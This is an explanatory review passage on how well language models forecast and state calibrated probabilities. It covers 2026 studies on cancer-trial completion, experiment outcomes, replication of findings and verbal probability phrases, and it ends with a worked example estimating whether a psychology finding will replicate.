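Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, studied a different kind of drift. They asked a model to answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its previous answers in view. Those answers contain no new evidence, so the average probabilities shouldn't change. In an example with Llama-3.1-8B, the probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the sequence with five answers that the model had given independently removed most of the shift. Fine-tuning (further training) with a penalty for drift also reduced it, without lowering accuracy.

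The questions tested common sense and other existing knowledge, so the results may not apply to forecasts. A model can also settle on a wrong answer. For an assistant that updates a forecast every week, it would be more useful to check whether last week's forecast predicts the direction of this week's change. If forecasts above 50% usually keep rising, the earlier ones were probably too cautious.

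### Forecasts that resolve years ahead

Testing coherence is most attractive when outcomes are far away. Paleka and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,000 checks from 900 questions that resolve by 2028, so that developers could compare forecasters without waiting for the outcomes. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about single-day share returns two, five and ten years ahead. The sure loss was between 0.007 and 0.008 at all three horizons, compared with 0.002 for the next day.

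Those questions are an easy case for a long-range test. A share's return on one day in 2035 depends little on anything that happens before then, so a model can answer from the usual spread of daily returns. Questions about when a technology will arrive or whether a government will fall are harder, because their answers depend on a long series of earlier events.

Coherence checks can still rule out some long-range forecasts. If an assistant gives a commercial fusion plant a 40% chance by 2032 and a 30% chance by 2035, it has made a mistake. But if one assistant gives 5% and 10% for these dates and another gives 40% and 60%, both pairs of forecasts are coherent, so the checks can't be used to tell which is closer to the truth.

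Anyone who prefers the more coherent of two long-range forecasters is assuming that the link between coherence and accuracy on short-range questions also holds over years. This is plausible for models that contradict themselves badly, since they would probably do badly at any range, but much less plausible for two models that both pass nearly every check. The 2028 benchmark will eventually let researchers test directly whether the models that contradicted themselves least were also the most accurate.

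## Estimates in research work

Most tests of forecasting techniques use yes-or-no questions about news and markets that resolve on a set date. People also ask AI research assistants to estimate whether an experiment will work, how large an effect is, whether an answer is right, or what would happen if some condition held. Recent studies suggest that models can often tell which research outcomes are more likely, but that their stated probabilities are unreliable and the errors differ from task to task.

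A research report can contain both the probability of an event and the assistant's confidence in its own answer. If an assistant gives a drug trial a 50% chance of success, that may be the best anyone can do, because nobody knows the outcome yet. If it is only 50% sure that an earlier trial enrolled 300 patients, it could look up the number.

### Whether a cancer trial will finish

In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, Fezzi (2026) asked four models for the probability that each of 675 phase 3 cancer trials would finish rather than stop early. Each model saw the trial's design from a public registry, including the treatments, the number of patients and the eligibility rules, but not its title or registry number. The models could not search. Since 75.4% of the trials finished, always answering 75.4% would have given a Brier score of 0.185.

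| Model | Average forecast | Brier score | After Platt scaling | AUC, main set | AUC, later trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.8% | 0.101 | 0.091 | 0.899 | 0.722 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 0.129 | 0.123 | 0.844 | 0.647 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 69.4% | 0.130 | 0.125 | 0.828 | 0.590 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 67.3% | 0.223 | 0.148 | 0.716 | 0.574 |

The AUC columns come from a version of the prompt that left out the number of patients, for reasons explained below. The later trials are 136 other trials whose final status appeared in the registry after 1 December 2025.

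Every model's average forecast was too low. Claude's was 9.6 percentage points too low, which adds about 0.009 to its Brier score, so correcting this bias explains nearly all of its gain from Platt scaling. DeepSeek answered exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials, and most of its much larger gain came from making those answers less extreme.

The scores on the main set are inflated because the registry replaces the planned number of patients with the number who actually enrolled when a trial ends, and trials that stop early have usually enrolled fewer. Median enrolment was 296 patients in completed trials and 96 in stopped ones. The ratio of actual to planned enrolment alone had an AUC of 0.755, while the planned number, the only enrolment figure a forecaster would have had at the start, was no better than guessing.

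The models had also memorised many of the trials. They returned the exact eight-digit registry number for 43% to 69% of the trials when shown only the design, without the enrolment figure. They ranked the trials about as well from the number and title alone as from the design. Their recall of outcomes was biased towards failure. Between 30% and 53% of the trials that a model recalled as stopped had finished. This bias may partly explain why the average forecasts were low.

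On the later trials, only Claude and GPT-5.5 were clearly better than guessing. Claude's training data run to June 2026, so it could have seen some of these outcomes, but that doesn't seem to explain its lead. Claude was barely ahead of GPT-5.5 on the 93 trials whose outcomes only Claude could have seen, and far ahead on the 43 whose outcomes neither could have seen, although only nine of those 43 had stopped.

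Fezzi reports calibration only for the main set. That set is a backtest with leakage, so a correction fitted to it would probably leave forecasts for new trials too extreme, as in other such backtests. DeepSeek's improvement therefore shows only that Platt scaling can correct badly calibrated forecasts.

Completing a trial is also different from showing that a drug works. Only 15.7% of the stopped trials in the wider dataset were reported as stopped for lack of benefit, and many of the others had trouble recruiting patients or ran out of money. When Fezzi counted only stops for lack of benefit as failures, 94% of the remaining trials had finished, and none of the four models' uncorrected forecasts beat a constant forecast based on older trials. All four models beat that constant forecast after their forecasts were corrected with Platt scaling.

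### What an experiment will show

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 15 models could predict the results of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology without web search. Some questions were multiple-choice, some required a written answer, and 28% required a number. A number counted as correct if it fell within a range that experts considered close enough. The models got 14% to 26% right, and human experts got about 20%. Guessing on the multiple-choice questions alone would give 10% to 13%, so the weakest models did little better than that.

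The experts were much better than the models at knowing which results they could predict. Both rated each question from 1 to 5 for how feasible it was to answer without running the experiment. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated lowest to about 80% on those they rated highest, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave. The models were more accurate on questions the experts had rated as predictable, so some questions were easier for them too, but their own ratings didn't reflect this. Someone planning experiments may do better to ask a specialist which of a model's predictions to trust than to ask the model.

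Background facts chosen by experts raised the models' accuracy by about three percentage points. When the models wrote their own background notes first, accuracy usually fell. This is a reason to be cautious about any technique that has a model list considerations before it answers, at least if the model can't check them. The models in this test, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are about a year old.

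*TasteVal* (2026) offers a useful way to judge how much models could still improve at predicting numerical results. It tests them on predicting the scores of machine-learning experiments, and measures each error relative to how much scores had typically changed from one experiment to the next. Predicting no change from the last score gives an error of 0.608, while repeating the same experiments with different random seeds suggests that an error of at least 0.211 is unavoidable. Models have closed about half of the gap between these two figures, which puts their error near 0.41.

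That figure measures a single best guess, so it doesn't show whether a model's stated uncertainty matches its errors. Testing that requires a range for each estimate, and a model is calibrated if about 80% of true values fall inside its 80% ranges. A model with small average errors could still give ranges that are much too narrow.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can judge a hypothesis from related experiments. A typical hypothesis is that a certain drug reduces the activity of a certain gene in one line of cancer cells. The model receives up to 16 results from similar drugs, genes or cells, and estimates the probability that the hypothesis is true. The researchers built 96,000 of these problems from published data on drugs, gene editing and inherited traits, and half of the hypotheses are true.

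GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 had AUCs of 0.737 and 0.752, so they could tell stronger hypotheses from weaker ones. But their Brier scores were no better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%. The researchers call the models underconfident, meaning that their probabilities were too low. This may be partly due to the design of the test. Most hypotheses of this kind are probably false in real data, so a low starting point is sensible for a model that hasn't been told the test set is balanced. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration a little but worsened their discrimination. Platt scaling brought their calibration close to that of a specially trained model.

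The models also overreacted to individual results. Suppose a result moves a model from 50% to 80%, which quadruples the odds, but in practice such results only double the odds that a hypothesis is true. The model should have moved to 67%. Kevin Murphy's formula for combining likelihood ratios needed a similar reduction.

Igoe and colleagues then trained an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on outcomes with proper scoring rules. The most accurate version had a Brier score of 0.177 and an AUC of 0.820. When they trained a version on two of the three subjects and tested it on the third, it kept 26% to 70% of the improvement in Brier score. Calibration carried over but discrimination didn't, which makes sense because a model can learn how confident to be from one subject and apply that to another, but it has to learn which genes matter in each subject separately.

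Not every research forecast errs in this direction. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained models to predict which research ideas would succeed and found that the models' token probabilities were overconfident.

### Confidence in the model's own answer

Models seem to be more confident in an answer when it is their own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six open models a general-knowledge question with one of its four possible answers, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They presented the answer as either the model's or the user's. The models' stated confidence averaged 18 percentage points higher when the same answer was presented as their own.

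The researchers suggest presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking the model for its confidence. This reduced calibration error by 0.18 on average. But three quarters of the answers in this test were wrong, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have helped. Always saying 25% would have earned a Brier score of 0.19, while the models' stated percentages scored between 0.25 and 0.70 in the ordinary chat format. The method takes one extra prompt and is worth trying, though it could make an assistant too cautious on questions it usually gets right.

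A model doesn't seem to be much better than other models at predicting whether its own answers will be right. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether Llama would answer a question correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen's were right 78.2%.

A record of past answers helped much more. The same researchers trained a small model on the successes and failures of eight models, and it judged Gemma-3-27B's answers with a calibration error of 0.029 and an AUC of 0.865, compared with 0.160 and 0.738 for Gemma's own stated confidence. They also tried adding five similar past questions to the prompt, with a note of whether each answer had been right. This reduced Qwen3-32B's calibration error from 0.161 to 0.103 when it judged Llama-3.1-8B's answers, but it didn't help Llama, the smaller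 model, judge its own. Specific past cases may therefore work where general warnings about overconfidence have failed, if the model is capable enough to use them.

These are quiz questions, and an assistant that searches has more ways to go wrong. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that tools for gathering evidence, such as web search, systematically make models overconfident, probably because a page that seems to support an answer raises confidence even if the page is wrong or irrelevant. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) points to errors early in a long task. If an assistant opens the wrong company's accounts in its second step, every later step can be correct and the final answer will still be wrong, but nothing near the end will lower the assistant's confidence. The paper therefore estimates confidence from the whole record of the task instead of the final answer.

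In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), agents were asked for their confidence in three ways, and each time it exceeded their success rate. The ratings still helped to rank the attempts, so a user could sensibly check the least confident claims first, but couldn't read "90% confident" as a 90% chance of being right. The cancer-trial forecasts erred in the opposite direction, so the two need different corrections.

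### Turning probabilities into words

Assistants often replace a number with a word such as "likely". In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested how well nine models do this. They gave each model 100 estimates of the same probability and asked it to choose one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". A score of 1 meant stronger phrases always went with higher probabilities and the model used the whole scale.

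GPT-5.4 scored 0.96, and the phrases it chose were within about 8 percentage points of what experts usually mean by them. Most of the other models, which were much smaller, were off by 24 to 41 points and tended to choose phrases that overstated the probability.

All nine models did badly at describing how certain the estimate itself was, meaning how widely the 100 numbers were spread. GPT-5.4 scored 0.37, and every model kept to moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain". The test was rather harsh, though, because models lost marks for never saying "completely uncertain" when they had little reason to say it. Even in the most uncertain cases, the numbers typically lay within about seven points of their average.

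A bigger difficulty is that readers disagree about what words for probability mean. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats a phrase as a distribution over the probabilities different readers might take from it. Its system estimates how confident an answer sounds and corrects that estimate with Platt scaling fitted to past answers. It then finds phrases that match the corrected value and has a model rewrite the answer with them. If answers that sound 80% sure are right only 55% of the time, "almost certainly" might become "possibly".

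This reduced calibration error by up to 58% on questions like those used to fit the correction. However, language models stood in for human readers, so the result depends on people interpreting the phrases as the models did. Printing the number beside the word is simpler and leaves less to interpretation. It also lets someone score the estimate later, which is impossible if the report only says success is "likely".

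### Conditional and long-range questions

Research advice often depends on a conditional forecast, such as whether a treatment would pass its trial if the company doubled the dose. If the company doesn't double the dose, nobody can score the forecast.

Scoring a conditional forecast only when its condition is met still rewards honest forecasts, but scores accumulate slowly. If each condition has a 10% chance of being met, 1,000 forecasts produce only about 100 scores.

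An accurate conditional forecast can also be a poor guide to the effect of an action, which is usually what the person asking wants to know. Suppose 60% of findings replicate when the original researchers published their plan in advance, compared with 40% of other findings. Then 60% is the right forecast for a team that publishes its plan. But careful researchers may be more likely to publish plans, so persuading a careless team to publish one might hardly change the chance that its findings replicate. The effect of an action is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it, and only one of those ever occurs.

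Alexander describes two responses to this. An assistant can make separate forecasts for many combinations of background facts and compare cases that differ only in the action. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a person but feasible for a model. At least one company does something similar, though no study has measured how well it works. The Forecasting Research Institute is also testing models on Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can replay the game from a saved position with a single change and see both outcomes, but skill at predicting the game may not carry over to predicting the effects of drug doses.

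Long-range questions are hard to score because the answers arrive too late to be useful. By the time a forecast for 2036 resolves, the developer will have replaced the model that made it, so a correction fitted to the results couldn't be applied to that model. Many of the results will also depend on the same few developments, such as how quickly AI speeds up drug discovery. Consistency checks can't make up for the missing outcomes.

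Asking for forecasts of milestones is a partial solution. An assistant that expects a new treatment by 2036 should also be able to say how likely a first human trial is by 2028, and that forecast can be scored early enough to be useful. This still assumes that a model that forecasts the milestones well will also forecast the final event well.

### A worked example: will this effect replicate?

Suppose a psychology paper reports a correlation of 0.25 between two traits in 120 people. Another team plans to repeat the study with 400 people, and someone asks an assistant whether the finding will replicate.

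People are fairly good at predicting whether findings will replicate. In SCORE, a large US-funded research programme on the credibility of social science, two methods of collecting human predictions were right 76% and 78% of the time, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Three automated systems in the same programme did much worse. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report that the systems failed to separate findings that replicated from those that didn't.

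The centre then ran an open competition for automated methods, which could include language models. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) announced the first results, and the Center for Open Science has since published two more rounds:

| Round | Claims | Replicated | Teams that beat a Brier score of 0.25 | Replicated, lowest-rated fifth | Replicated, highest-rated fifth |
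|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 52% | 0 of 10 | about 4 points below highest | – |
| 2 | 130 | 55% | 15 of 15 | 33% | 78% |
| 3 | 41 | 46% | 8 of 15 | 29% | 61% |

These figures use each team's best set of forecasts, so they slightly overstate the teams' performance. The centre considers a score consistently below 0.20 necessary for practical use.

Before the assistant estimates whether a finding will replicate, it should choose a definition of successful replication. Here it uses the most common one, a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original. The evidence for this step is strong. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to replicate findings from 164 papers, of which between 28.6% and 74.8% replicated, depending on which of 13 definitions was used.

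**The assistant starts from the base rate.** By that definition, 49.3% of the papers replicated, so its first estimate is 50%. The comparison is reasonable because nearly all of those replications were large enough to detect an effect of the original size, as this one would be. Every team in the first round of the competition lost to a constant forecast of 50%, which is good evidence that the base rate is hard to beat. There is only weak evidence that telling a model to start from the base rate improves its forecasts.

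Researchers can average an assistant's estimates over several runs. In this example, the assistant reads the paper, searches for related studies and identifies the small sample in each of five separate runs. Its estimates are 30%, 35%, 40%, 40% and 45%, which average 38%. The Brier score of that average is 0.0026 better than the runs' average score, whatever the outcome. It is less clear how much averaging helps in research work generally. In the cancer-trial audit, repeated forecasts typically varied by only about two points, which leaves almost nothing to gain, although those models didn't search.

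To check its earlier 38% estimate for coherence, the assistant estimates in a new session the correlation that the new study will find. Its middle estimate is 0.10, which is also the median for replications in the 2026 study, compared with 0.25 for the originals. With 400 people, a correlation has to be above about 0.098 to be statistically significant, so an estimate of 0.10 implies roughly a 50% chance of success. This conflicts with the earlier 38%, and averaging the two gives 44%. Averaging here is an extrapolation, because the closest test averaged a forecast with its negation and used news events. Giving the two estimates equal weight is also a judgement.

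The 44% estimate is best left as it is. Extremizing it by √3 would lower it to 40%, and nothing here supports that change. In the last round of the competition, the claims that teams rated most likely to replicate did so far less often than predicted, which suggests overconfidence.

**Assistants should ask a person, if possible.** Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, had people trade alongside algorithms in prediction markets on 30 replications. The mixed markets mostly matched or beat markets of algorithms alone, except in marketing and education. With only five claims per field, the result is suggestive at best, and the algorithms weren't language models.

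The assistant records its 44% forecast that the effect will replicate, along with the date, the definition of success, the model version and the five original forecasts. The Brier score will be 0.31 if the effect replicates and 0.19 if it doesn't. Even if 44% is exactly right, the expected score is 0.246, barely better than the 0.25 from saying 50%, so one result will show almost nothing about the assistant's calibration. A large bias toward forecasts that are too high or too low would show up after about 100 similar forecasts.

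The evidence for keeping such a record comes from experiments with people and from Xiao and colleagues' results on quiz questions, so applying it to research work is partly extrapolation. The record also has to come from the same field as the claims being forecast. The first two rounds of the competition covered social and behavioural science in general, while the third covered health behaviour, where fewer claims replicated. The Center for Open Science suspects that teams had anchored on the earlier, higher rate. If anchoring makes forecasts ten percentage points too high, it adds only about 0.01 to the Brier score, but in a field where good forecasts barely beat 0.25, that is enough to make them less accurate than forecasting 50% every time.
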